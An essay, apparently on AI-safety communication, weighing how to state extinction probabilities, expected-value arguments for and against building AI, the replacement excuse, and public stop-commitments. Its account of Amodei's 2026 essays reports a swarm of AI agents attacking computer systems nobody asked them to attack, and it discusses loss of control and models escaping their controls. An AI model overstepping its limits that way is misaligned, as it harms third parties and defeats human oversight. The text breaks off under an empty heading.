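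> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036, if companies keep developing it as they do now and governments add no new limits. I estimate a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, a 40% chance that we lose control of it if they do, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if we lose control. These numbers are my judgements, not measurements, and small changes to them give a total anywhere from 5% to 18%. Some experts I respect think the risk is close to zero. The best evidence for my estimate is that we have no reliable way to control a system much more capable than we are, and the best evidence against it is that today's systems can't do anything like this. I would lower my estimate if a method of control held up when outsiders tried to break it, and raise it if AI began to improve itself faster than we could test it. My company is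 still building these systems. My job is to test whether we can control them, and we publish the tests that fail.

The last sentence is worth including only if it is true and a listener can confirm it. In an interview she would have time for one sentence:

> I'd put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at about one in ten if we carry on as we are. This is my judgement, not a measurement. My job is to find out whether we can control what my company is building.

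She says what kind of number she is giving, which answers Gold's complaint that people mistake such figures for findings. She also avoids opening with "I'm not sure", which made the sports advisers less credible. None of the experiments tested a sentence like hers, and the last clause of her sentence will make some listeners ask why she is helping to build the technology.

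## Showing expected-value reasoning

A speaker who wants people to act on a probability of extinction also has to say what is at stake, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers did in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Gowers had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced immediately after winning a Fields Medal that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians can reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers wrote, the work is surely worth doing, because "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

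The arithmetic is a single multiplication. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Reading it as a thousandth of a 10% risk gives a fall to 9.99%, or only 830,000 expected lives saved. The result is also an average, not a forecast. There is a 99.9% probability that the mathematicians' work makes no difference to whether humanity survives and a 0.1% probability that it saves everybody, so in no outcome does it save exactly eight million people. Saying "this would save eight million lives" without the word "expected" therefore changes the claim.

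### How the same method can justify the risk

Gowers uses expected value to argue for precaution. With other inputs, the method can favour building a technology that might kill everyone.

Suppose a developer thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and will otherwise cure enough diseases to give each living person 10 extra years. Suppose also that the average person has 40 years left. Building it then gives each person an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9 years and an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4 years. The net gain is 5 years per person, or more than 40 billion years of life worldwide, so the developer concludes that it would be wrong not to build.

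In general, if p is the probability of extinction, B the years gained if all goes well and L the years lost if it doesn't, building comes out ahead whenever (1 − p)B is greater than pL. That is the same as

p < B / (B + L).

If AI would add 10 years to each life (B = 10), the developer should accept any risk below 20%. The limit rises to 71% if B is 100 years and to 96% if B is 1,000 years. Nobody has evidence about B that could distinguish between these cases, so a developer who is optimistic enough about medicine can justify almost any risk.

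People who accept the method can still dispute this use of it. The developer counted only people alive today. Counting everyone who would be born if humanity survived makes L enormous and the acceptable risk tiny. The developer also compared building now only with never building. If waiting five years would halve the risk, the balance becomes (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 40) = 7.5 years each, minus the loss to people who die during the wait. Waiting is then probably better.

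Neither correction deals with consent. The total is the same whether the 8.3 billion people agreed to the gamble or never heard of it.

Gowers asks mathematicians to give up some of their time to protect other people, and anyone who thinks the work is pointless can decline. The developer exposes everyone to a danger in return for a benefit that the developer has estimated. The developer's reasoning is much closer to the endorsements of harm that reduced trust in leaders in the pandemic study. No experiment has directly compared these two uses of expected value, so the difference in how audiences would react is inferred from the pandemic results.

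*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* supports the same conclusion with a game-theory model. In the model, people earn trust by contributing to a shared project, because making that sacrifice shows that they would also make sacrifices to keep faith with a partner later. The size of the benefit to the group doesn't affect whether they earn that trust. If real audiences behave like this, Tsimerman's decision to give up his research adds more to his credibility than the figure of eight million lives does.

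Precaution can also harm people who never agreed to it. Suppose a treaty to slow AI delayed new medicines, and a million patients died as a result. If the treaty saved eight million lives in expectation, it would still have the higher expected value. An advocate who defends it on those grounds is endorsing harm to some people for the sake of others, and should expect the same suspicion as the developer.

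### Experiments on people who calculate

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) studied trust directly, using two economic games. In one, participants could find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding, or cooperate without checking. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Observers saw participants who cooperated without calculating as more trustworthy, and those participants were in fact more trustworthy. Participants also cooperated this way more often when others could see how they decided. "There are reputational benefits to being uncalculating," the senior author, David Rand, says in *Reputation improves for those who give without calculation* (Hathaway, 2016).

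*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) sets out the usual explanation, which is again predictability. Someone who checks how much they would sacrifice by helping may refuse when the sacrifice is large.

The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers and succeeded with 14. Their replication for the paper by Jordan and colleagues used 1,826 participants, against 735 in the original, and FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists it as a failure. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that a failed replication does not necessarily extend to a paper's other results, so this one weakens the paper but does not refute all of it.

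Even if the finding is sound, it concerns people who check what they would lose by helping, whereas Gowers was counting benefits to others. A closer parallel is an AI company that works out how much revenue a safety measure would cost before deciding whether to adopt it.

In *Corporate risk analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) tested whether the way a company made a safety decision affects the punitive damages people would award against it. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a case about a car company that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a vehicle. The company did not make the change, and people died. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision,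 then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up study with 206 people added two more accounts, and Viscusi (2015) reports both studies together in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
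| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of the safety improvements similar studies had produced (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the higher value on life received the larger penalty. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring: jurors felt they had to exceed the $3 million starting figure. The award came back down only in the presentation where jurors learned that earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This may show that explaining an analysis helps, but jurors may have been responding to the better safety record that this presentation also gave the company.

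Viscusi thinks jurors make a mistake when they punish a company for analysing a risk, because society is safer when companies think carefully about risk. The psychologist Robert MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the results may partly reflect a disagreement about values. Ford had decided against an $11 change to its Pinto car, although it expected the change to prevent almost 200 deaths from burns. People who condemn that decision may understand the arithmetic and still think it is the wrong way to decide.

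The scenarios also differed in what the company knew. In the scenario without an analysis, the company "did not believe" the risk would be significant, while in the other it had estimated the deaths and gone ahead, which many people would consider worse whatever method it had used. An AI developer who has publicly put the risk of extinction at 10% is already going ahead despite a risk it has estimated, whether or not it publishes the expected-value calculation.

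In every version, the company had declined to make the car safer. Viscusi didn't include a company that decided to spend the money because of its analysis, so his results are a warning to the developer in the invented example but have little bearing on Gowers.

Van Zant and Moore (2015), in *Leaders’ Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, measured support for a leader's policy and judgements of the leader's character. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support*, 252 participants read about a chief executive who wanted to give employees free, healthy meals. Some read that he wanted to improve employees' well-being, and others that he wanted them to work longer hours and take fewer sick days. Participants given the moral reason supported the plan more and thought better of the executive. In another experiment, with 251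 people, the researchers first described the executive's character. When they described him as kind and compassionate, participants supported the meals whichever reason he gave. People's beliefs about a leader's private motives also affected their support more than the leader's public stance did, so an AI company that speaks of duty will gain little support from listeners who think it is motivated by money.

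The practical reason in these experiments was the company's own profit, whereas "eight million expected lives" is a practical reason with a moral purpose. Research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) is closer to this case. Participants read arguments from politicians, business leaders and ordinary people, and took those based on rights, duty and justice as signs of stronger moral conviction than those based on harms and benefits. But conviction is not the same as trust, since a listener can be sure that a campaigner is sincere and still think the campaigner is wrong about AI.

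### Whether to show the calculation

The case for leading with a duty is strongest when the duty is the speaker's real reason. Gowers describes such a duty in his post. He writes that he had avoided thinking about extinction partly because he feared what it would require of him. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. Many readers will find this easier to grasp than eight million expected lives, and it doesn't depend on the 0.1%. The calculation can follow, to show that the effort is worthwhile.

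Moral language can backfire, though. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested climate messages with five moral frames on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a person's moral values didn't make the message more effective, but a mismatch made it seem less effective. A speaker who doesn't know the audience should choose a duty that nearly everyone accepts, such as not endangering other people's children. Leading with a duty also does little for the developer, who can say "We have a duty to cure disease" but is still defending a one-in-ten risk to people who never agreed to it.

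Publishing the full calculation lets other people find its mistakes. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. GM had valued the deaths that a safer fuel tank would prevent at about $2.20 a car, and the plaintiffs put the cost of moving the tank at $8.59. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." But Viscusi points out that GM's value of life was 35 times too low. At the $7 million per life that economists then favoured, the benefit was $77 a car, far more than the safer tank cost. Nobody could have shown this without seeing GM's inputs, and the developer's figure of 10 extra years of life needs the same scrutiny.

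Regulators need calculations as well, because the US government requires its agencies to assess the costs and benefits of every major regulation. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, calls the value of a statistical life the most influential single number in estimating the benefits. It comes mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $9.1 million between them for one expected death, and $9.1 million was the figure the Department of Transportation used in 2015. At that rate, a rule that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $3 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. An official could set that against the cost of the rule, and ask where the 0.1 came from. (Whether a value based on small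 risks to individual workers applies to the death of everyone at once is another question the official should ask.)

Some audiences are also more used to this kind of reasoning. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens and were less inclined to demand zero risk. But teaching the method on the spot may not work. In Viscusi (2002), mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to make them weigh costs and benefits efficiently.

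The best argument for leaving the calculation out is that it often adds nothing. Nobody has measured how much a mathematics institute would reduce the risk of extinction, and multiplying a guess by the world's population gives a larger number but no more information. A campaigner who would support safety tests whether they saved eight million expected lives or eight thousand can argue for the tests without citing either figure.

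This argument doesn't cover a speaker who relied on a calculation and keeps it private. Others can't check the calculation, and a lawsuit or leak may reveal it at a worse time. In Viscusi's sequel, the median award was $3 million even when the company said it had ignored its analysis. Secrecy can also damage the work being kept secret. GM's 315-page report on a faulty ignition switch that caused at least 13 deaths mentions no safety studies of the switch, and Viscusi suspects that carmakers stopped doing such studies because of earlier verdicts. He proposes barring plaintiffs from using a company's analysis against it if the company followed the government's methods. AI companies would have trouble qualifying for this protection, since governments have no agreed method for calculating a risk of extinction.

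For most public advocacy, the best choice is to state the duty first, give one line of arithmetic, and publish the rest where anyone can examine it. A company that relies on a calculation to justify endangering the public should publish the whole calculation. It will probably lose trust, but the people it endangers have the strongest claim to see the numbers.

### One appeal written two ways

Suppose an advocate wants a law that requires outside safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI systems. She thinks the tests would cost $2 billion a year for ten years and cut the risk of extinction over that time by 0.1 percentage points. Both figures are invented. With the calculation first, she might write:

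> Outside safety tests would cost about $20 billion over ten years. If they cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 8.3 million lives in expectation, at about $2,400 each. American regulators have valued a life at $9.1 million. The tests would be worth the money even if they cut the risk by only a thousandth as much as I expect.

An official can check every step and replace any input. The last sentence is especially useful because it shows that her conclusion would hold even if her least certain number were far off. But she has put a price on lives, which went badly for the companies in Viscusi's experiment, and a reader may conclude that she would drop the tests if they became expensive enough. She also never explains why companies should be the ones to prove their systems are safe.

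With the duty first, she might write:

> No company should release a system that could endanger everyone until outsiders have tested it. We expect this of companies that make aircraft and medicines, and AI companies owe us the same. I can't say exactly how much danger the tests would remove. But if they lowered the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would save about eight million lives on average, for about $2 billion a year. Our full calculation is on our website, starting with the numbers we are least sure of.

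Readers of this version can see what she will still support if the estimate changes, and that the companies owe something to the people they put at risk. It is somewhat less precise, and an official has to open a second document to find the cost per life. Her opening sentence also commits her to more than the calculation does. If she would let a company skip the tests in an emergency, "no company" is too strong and she should state the exception.

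## Defending the decision to build: "someone will build it anyway"

A developer who weighs benefits against a risk of extinction has to explain why anyone may impose that risk on other people. The replacement argument avoids this problem by assuming that the danger will exist whoever takes part. Politicians have used the same argument to defend arms sales. In October 2016, some British members of parliament wanted to suspend sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that British weapons had played a part in war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then a government minister, told them that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with less respect for humanitarian law. The example comes from *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), which tests how the argument affects behaviour.

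An AI company's version has four steps:

1. Others will build dangerous AI whether or not we do.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. Our presence lowers the total risk.
4. So we should build.

People usually argue about the first two steps, but the third can be false even if both are true. A careful company can make its own systems safer and still make other developers' systems more dangerous, for example by giving those developers a reason to hurry. The fourth step also needs the moral assumption that we should do whatever lowers the total risk. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a machine that might kill everyone can accept the first three steps and still refuse to build it.

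### Marginal risk

The third step is a claim about marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk can be negative, and a company that uses the replacement argument is claiming that its presence makes the total risk lower.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% without the careful lab. The lab invents safety methods that its rivals copy, which removes 2 percentage points. But it also builds very good models, and its rivals cut short their testing to keep up, which puts back 3 points. The total is

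20 − 2 + 3 = 21%.

The lab's decision to build raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, so the argument fails by its own standard. This is true even if the lab is the most careful developer in the world and its rivals are as reckless as it says. If the catastrophe is extinction, one percentage point is 83 million expected deaths.

Nobody can measure these effects to within a percentage point. If each estimate could be wrong by 2 points in either direction, the lab removes between 0 and 4 points and adds between 1 and 5. The total could then be anywhere from 17% to 25%, so the lab doesn't know whether it is helping.

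The argument also depends on whether the company is defending its decision to start or its decision to continue. Suppose the lab in the example now considers closing. Its rivals have already sped up, so closing would undo only 1 of the 3 points, and the world would lose the 2 points of protection. The total would be 21 − 1 + 2 = 22%. Closing would therefore make things worse, even though opening the lab did too. Its founders could truthfully say that the world is safer if they carry on, and a listener could mistake this for proof that they were right to begin.

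### George the chemist

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), partly reprinted in Warburton's *Philosophy* (2005). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. In a passage quoted in *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas*, the older man replies that the laboratory will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

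Williams stipulates that the work will go on without George, that his replacement would be worse, and that George's presence would slow the research. An AI company would have to prove the equivalent claims about itself. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job.

Williams objects to the idea of responsibility behind that answer. He calls it negative responsibility, meaning that if I refuse to do something knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome, I am responsible for that outcome. He thinks this leaves out the other person's part in it. In his second case, a traveller named Jim can shoot one captive, or refuse and let a soldier named Pedro shoot all twenty. If Jim refuses, he doesn't make Pedro shoot anybody, because Pedro has intentions of his own. Williams says the captain in charge would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". An AI company makes a similar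 mistake when it says competition leaves it no choice. It could choose not to build, but it believes that would turn out worse.

Williams also considers the effect of setting a precedent. People tend to think they may do what someone else has done, even when their situation is different. He sets this aside for George, who isn't prominent enough for anyone to copy him. But the head of a leading AI company is prominent enough to be copied, and when people known for their caution start building, less cautious people may conclude that building is acceptable.

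Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist in George's position in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). Glover judges acts by their outcomes. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people claim to make no difference far too easily.

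Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that puts only slight pressure on each of its rivals can't count that pressure as zero.

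Glover also considers side effects. A scientist who turns the job down may do more useful research instead, which the other candidates probably wouldn't have done. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals and warns that it is hard to tell where one begins or how fast it will go. A race between AI companies could be a spiral, which makes the 3 points in the example much harder to estimate than the 2.

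Side effects don't always decide whether the scientist should take the job. Glover allows that taking it may be right if the scientist has a large family, no influence and no other prospects. He is unimpressed by what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. He thinks it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. But he adds that we can admire someone for refusing while thinking the refusal was a mistake. Similarly, a lab leader could be right to build AI and still lose people's trust by doing so.

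George's case differs importantly from an AI company's because there is only one vacancy, so if he takes the job, the zealous chemist can't. Starting an AI company doesn't remove its reckless rivals, so the company can lower the risk they create only by improving their behaviour or outcompeting them.

### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Falk and colleagues tested what people do when they expect someone else to cause the harm anyway. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, so they knew what they were choosing. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable and would otherwise have gassed them all, which participants learned only afterwards.)

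Of the participants who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the €10. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without seeing each other's choices. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of participants took the money, and every mouse died. *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study by Falk and Szech, reported the same pattern.

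A person who weighs outcomes has to ask how likely it is that all seven others will refuse, since only then can one more refusal save the mice. Call this chance p, and let c be the amount of money that would just compensate the person for the deaths of the eight mice. Refusing costs €10 and saves the mice with probability p, so it is worthwhile only if

p × c > €10.

Someone who would need €80 to kill the mice alone will take €10 in a group once the chance that their refusal would save the mice falls below one in eight. Participants valued the lives of the eight mice at an estimated €71 on average. Those who thought their own refusal was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money. About 14% of participants seemed to follow a rule against killing and refused whatever they expected the others to do.

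A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled the group's whole €120 donation, 58.3% took it, and no group gave anything. When group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% took the money, and only two of 30 groups saved the donation. Once one member had cancelled it, about 95% of those who followed took the €10.

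When 87 outsiders with nothing to gain from the choices estimated the chance that everyone else would refuse, their estimates were similar to the participants'. Both overestimated that chance. So the participants sincerely believed that someone else would do it anyway, rather than talking themselves into thinking others would be selfish. They were right, partly because so many people acted on that belief. An AI company's leaders may likewise be honest and right about what their rivals will do, and the rivals may be building for the same reason.

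When the charity groups played a second time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points, but they barely changed among people who decided alone. Repetition also mattered in a 2013 mouse experiment from which Falk and Szech had concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but traced it to repeated play, not to the market. Repetition can't explain the main result of the group experiments, because that result already appeared in the first round.

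Social norms may limit the use of this excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people act more selfishly when a competitor might do the deal instead. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people used the excuse where no social norm existed, but not where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. In the published version, they say only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect. There is no settled norm for when a company may build a system that it thinks could kill everyone, so on this evidence the excuse should work well in AI.

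These experiments show how people excuse their own choices. They didn't test whether listeners trust someone who gives the excuse in public. No participant could claim to kill mice more carefully than someone else would, and refusing could never lead to more deaths, whereas an AI company argues that its refusal might. The results therefore count against saying "it makes no difference whether we build", but are less relevant to the argument that "it is safer if we do".

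Andrew Fastow, who helped hide the energy company Enron's losses as its finance chief, had used similar reasoning but later rejected it. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had objected, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared this reasoning to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

### How Amodei defends building

In two essays in the autumn of 2026, Amodei made a more careful argument than "someone will build it anyway" and admitted some of its weaknesses.

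In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would deny people its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He proposes a middle way in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that he has long rejected the idea of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the danger very small.

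This can sound inconsistent with his probability estimates, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave as 10% to 25%. They are consistent if the estimate averages over choices people haven't yet made. If the risk were 5% in a careful world and 45% in a careless one, and both worlds were equally likely, the overall risk would be 25%. But Anthropic makes only some of those choices, and its rivals and several governments make the rest. Members of the public make almost none, so they may still feel that someone is rolling dice on their behalf.

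Amodei answers the third step with the "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to match them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He claims that a company run this way could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This means its marginal risk could be negative, a more exact claim than most defences of building make.

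He also grants the main objection, that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In terms of the invented example, he accepts that both the 2 points and the 3 points are real. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the first effect has been larger, but he doesn't estimate either, and the recruiting story is evidence only for the first.

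He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Only the first reason is a replacement argument. JD Vance, the US vice president, had made the same point on a podcast, asking whether China would also pause if America did.

Amodei does want to slow AI development, though. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026, after AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

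These positions are compatible because the replacement argument works only against one company slowing down alone. Its rivals could overtake it, but a rule that binds every company would remove that problem. So Amodei asks for coordination that would let leading developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. If so, whether China will build it anyway depends partly on American policy, and the possibility is a weaker reason to hurry than it first appears.

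In the November essay, Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible, then adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The replacement argument doesn't support this promise. If safe AI proved impossible, authoritarian states might still try to build AI, and a company that cared only about the total risk might stay in the race to slow them down. A company that would stop anyway is following a rule against building what it believes nobody can make safe. Listeners who want to know what a developer will never do should find such a rule more reassuring than another comparison of risks.

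However, it is a loose promise, because Anthropic alone decides what it believes and Amodei doesn't name any evidence that would change that belief. The test is also easy to pass, since someone can think safe AI is possible in principle and still think the model their company is training this month is too dangerous.

### Who decides, and why every lab can say the same

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says. His complaint is about power, and he asks why the leader of the company winning the race should set the pace. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks nobody can read the September essay neutrally, and that people who trust Amodei will find it responsible while people who don't will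 find more salesmanship.

The later November essay answers part of this. It proposes laws covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. These proposals would give legislatures and courts more power over Anthropic. But until such laws pass, Anthropic will keep deciding for itself whether a danger to everyone is acceptable, and being more careful than its rivals doesn't give it anyone's permission to do so.

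Mowshowitz attacks the third step. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to join both races. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the trade is good. Amodei replies in the essay that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that a company can influence others from behind, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz uses this against him. A company that says it must build to have influence still has to explain why it must be first. In the invented example, a lab that stayed in second place might remove 1.5 points instead of 2 and add 1 point instead of 3, for a total of 19.5% instead of 21%.

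Any company can also make this argument. Suppose five companies each decide to build because they think the other four are less careful. At most one can be right, but all five build. If each adds one percentage point of risk, as in the example, the risk rises from 20% to 25%.

One reply is that an argument can be true for one company even if four others misuse it. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's answer to the question "what if everybody did that?" Once you describe the scientist's act in full, as taking weapons work that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, the question gives the same result as asking about one scientist's choice. Glover also warns that a country could be destroyed if it disarms because it would be good if all countries did. Similarly, a careful lab that withdraws because reckless labs use its argument may leave AI development to them.

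The reply is partly sound, but it assumes that other companies will act the same way whatever one company does. AI companies watch each other, so one company's decision to build changes what the next one expects and does. Even where the argument is true, the public hears it in the same words from careful and reckless companies. Only evidence that the reckless ones couldn't produce would help people tell them apart.

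### What a candid version contains

That evidence has to cover each step. For the first, a company can name the rivals that have the chips and staff to build a comparable system, and say how soon it expects them to do so. If its own departure would delay them by two years, it should say that too. For the second, it can compare published safety tests and incidents, including its own. For the third, which is the hardest, it should list both the safety practices that rivals adopted because of it and the launches they brought forward because of it. Amodei's story about recruits would be more convincing if he named the practices and the companies that changed.

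The company should then say what it would give up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice. A specific example, with the date and roughly what the company lost, would give listeners something to check. A company shouldn't expect people to believe that it exists for the sake of caution if its caution has never lost it money.

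It also needs to name an observation that would make it stop building. A failed test would be a better condition than "if we came to believe safe AI is impossible", which describes a change of mind that nobody outside the company can see, provided the company says in advance who runs the test and what counts as failure. The company should also say whether it would stop if its rivals carried on. Anthropic has given competition as a reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, so listeners will want to know whether a company would keep a promise to stop under the same pressure.

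An invented company might put all this as follows:

> Two other companies could build a system like ours within a year, and both publish fewer safety tests than we do. We think our safety work lowers the total risk by about 2 points and the competition we create adds about 1 point. Either figure could be badly wrong. Last year we held back a model for four months and lost our largest customer as a result. We will stop training if outside testers show that our model can escape its controls and we can't fix the problem within 90 days, even if our rivals carry on. We want a law that holds all of us to that rule.

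The last sentence follows from the argument, because if the danger comes from less careful developers, the company should want a law that makes them more careful, and it can't reasonably ask for an exemption. Listeners can judge how sincere the company is by asking whom the law would stop. A requirement to run tests that the company already runs would require nothing new of the company but would burden its rivals, which is close to what Karpf suspects. Amodei's proposed speed limit is harder to interpret, since it could hold back the leading company or protect its lead. The company could settle the question by supporting a version of the limit that would still bind it if it fell behind.

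## Making a public commitment that others can check

A company that promises to stop training if its model fails a safety test is telling people how it will act, which they want to know because it holds power over them. But the company could break its promise, so people need some reason to believe it.

### Experiments on promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired strangers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a one-time game. An investor chooses whether to join a partnership. If the investor stays out, each person gets $5. If the investor joins, the partner can keep $14 and leave the investor with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays the investor $12 unless it comes up 1. An investor who gets nothing can't tell whether the partner kept the $14 or rolled a 1. In standard theory, a selfish partner would never roll and an investor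 who knew this would stay out, so nothing the partner says beforehand should matter.

In practice it mattered a lot. Without messages, 44% of partners chose to roll and 56% of investors joined. When partners could first send a written note, the figures rose to 67% and 74%. The researchers then made staying out more attractive, at $7 each, and notes still roughly doubled both rates, from 25% to 49% for rolling and from 23% to 47% for joining. Across the two versions, 79% of partners who promised to roll did so, against 33% of those who sent no promise. Investors joined 79% of the time after a promise and 37% of the time without one. (Partners decided for themselves whether to promise, so some of this gap probably exists because cooperative people make more promises.)

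When investors wrote the notes to their partners instead, 39% of partners rolled, slightly fewer than with no notes.

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone. In the $5 version with notes, partners who rolled thought investors expected 73% of partners to roll, while partners who kept the money thought investors expected 45% to. Vanberg (2008) disagrees in *Why do people keep their promises*. He had some participants change partners after the messages, so they faced a stranger who had received a promise from somebody else. They knew the stranger expected cooperation, but this didn't make them more likely to cooperate. He concludes that people care about keeping their own word, whatever the other person expects. If he is right, a new chief executive may feel little obligation to keep a predecessor's promise, even when the public is still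 relying on it.

Reputation doesn't seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that the data were statistically indistinguishable when other researchers repeated the 2006 experiment so that even the experimenters couldn't link people to their choices. The wording does matter, though. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let partners send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had with no messages. A company that signs a standard pledge alongside its competitors may be making a similar ready-made promise.

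These experiments give some reason to think that people trust commitments and are often right to. But breaking a promise gained a participant $4, the same person made the promise and later chose whether to keep it, and the whole exchange took about an hour. An AI company may have to keep a promise for several years, through a change of leadership, and when breaking it would be worth billions of dollars. Nobody in these experiments judged a company's promise about AI risk.

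### Why a sincere promise may not last

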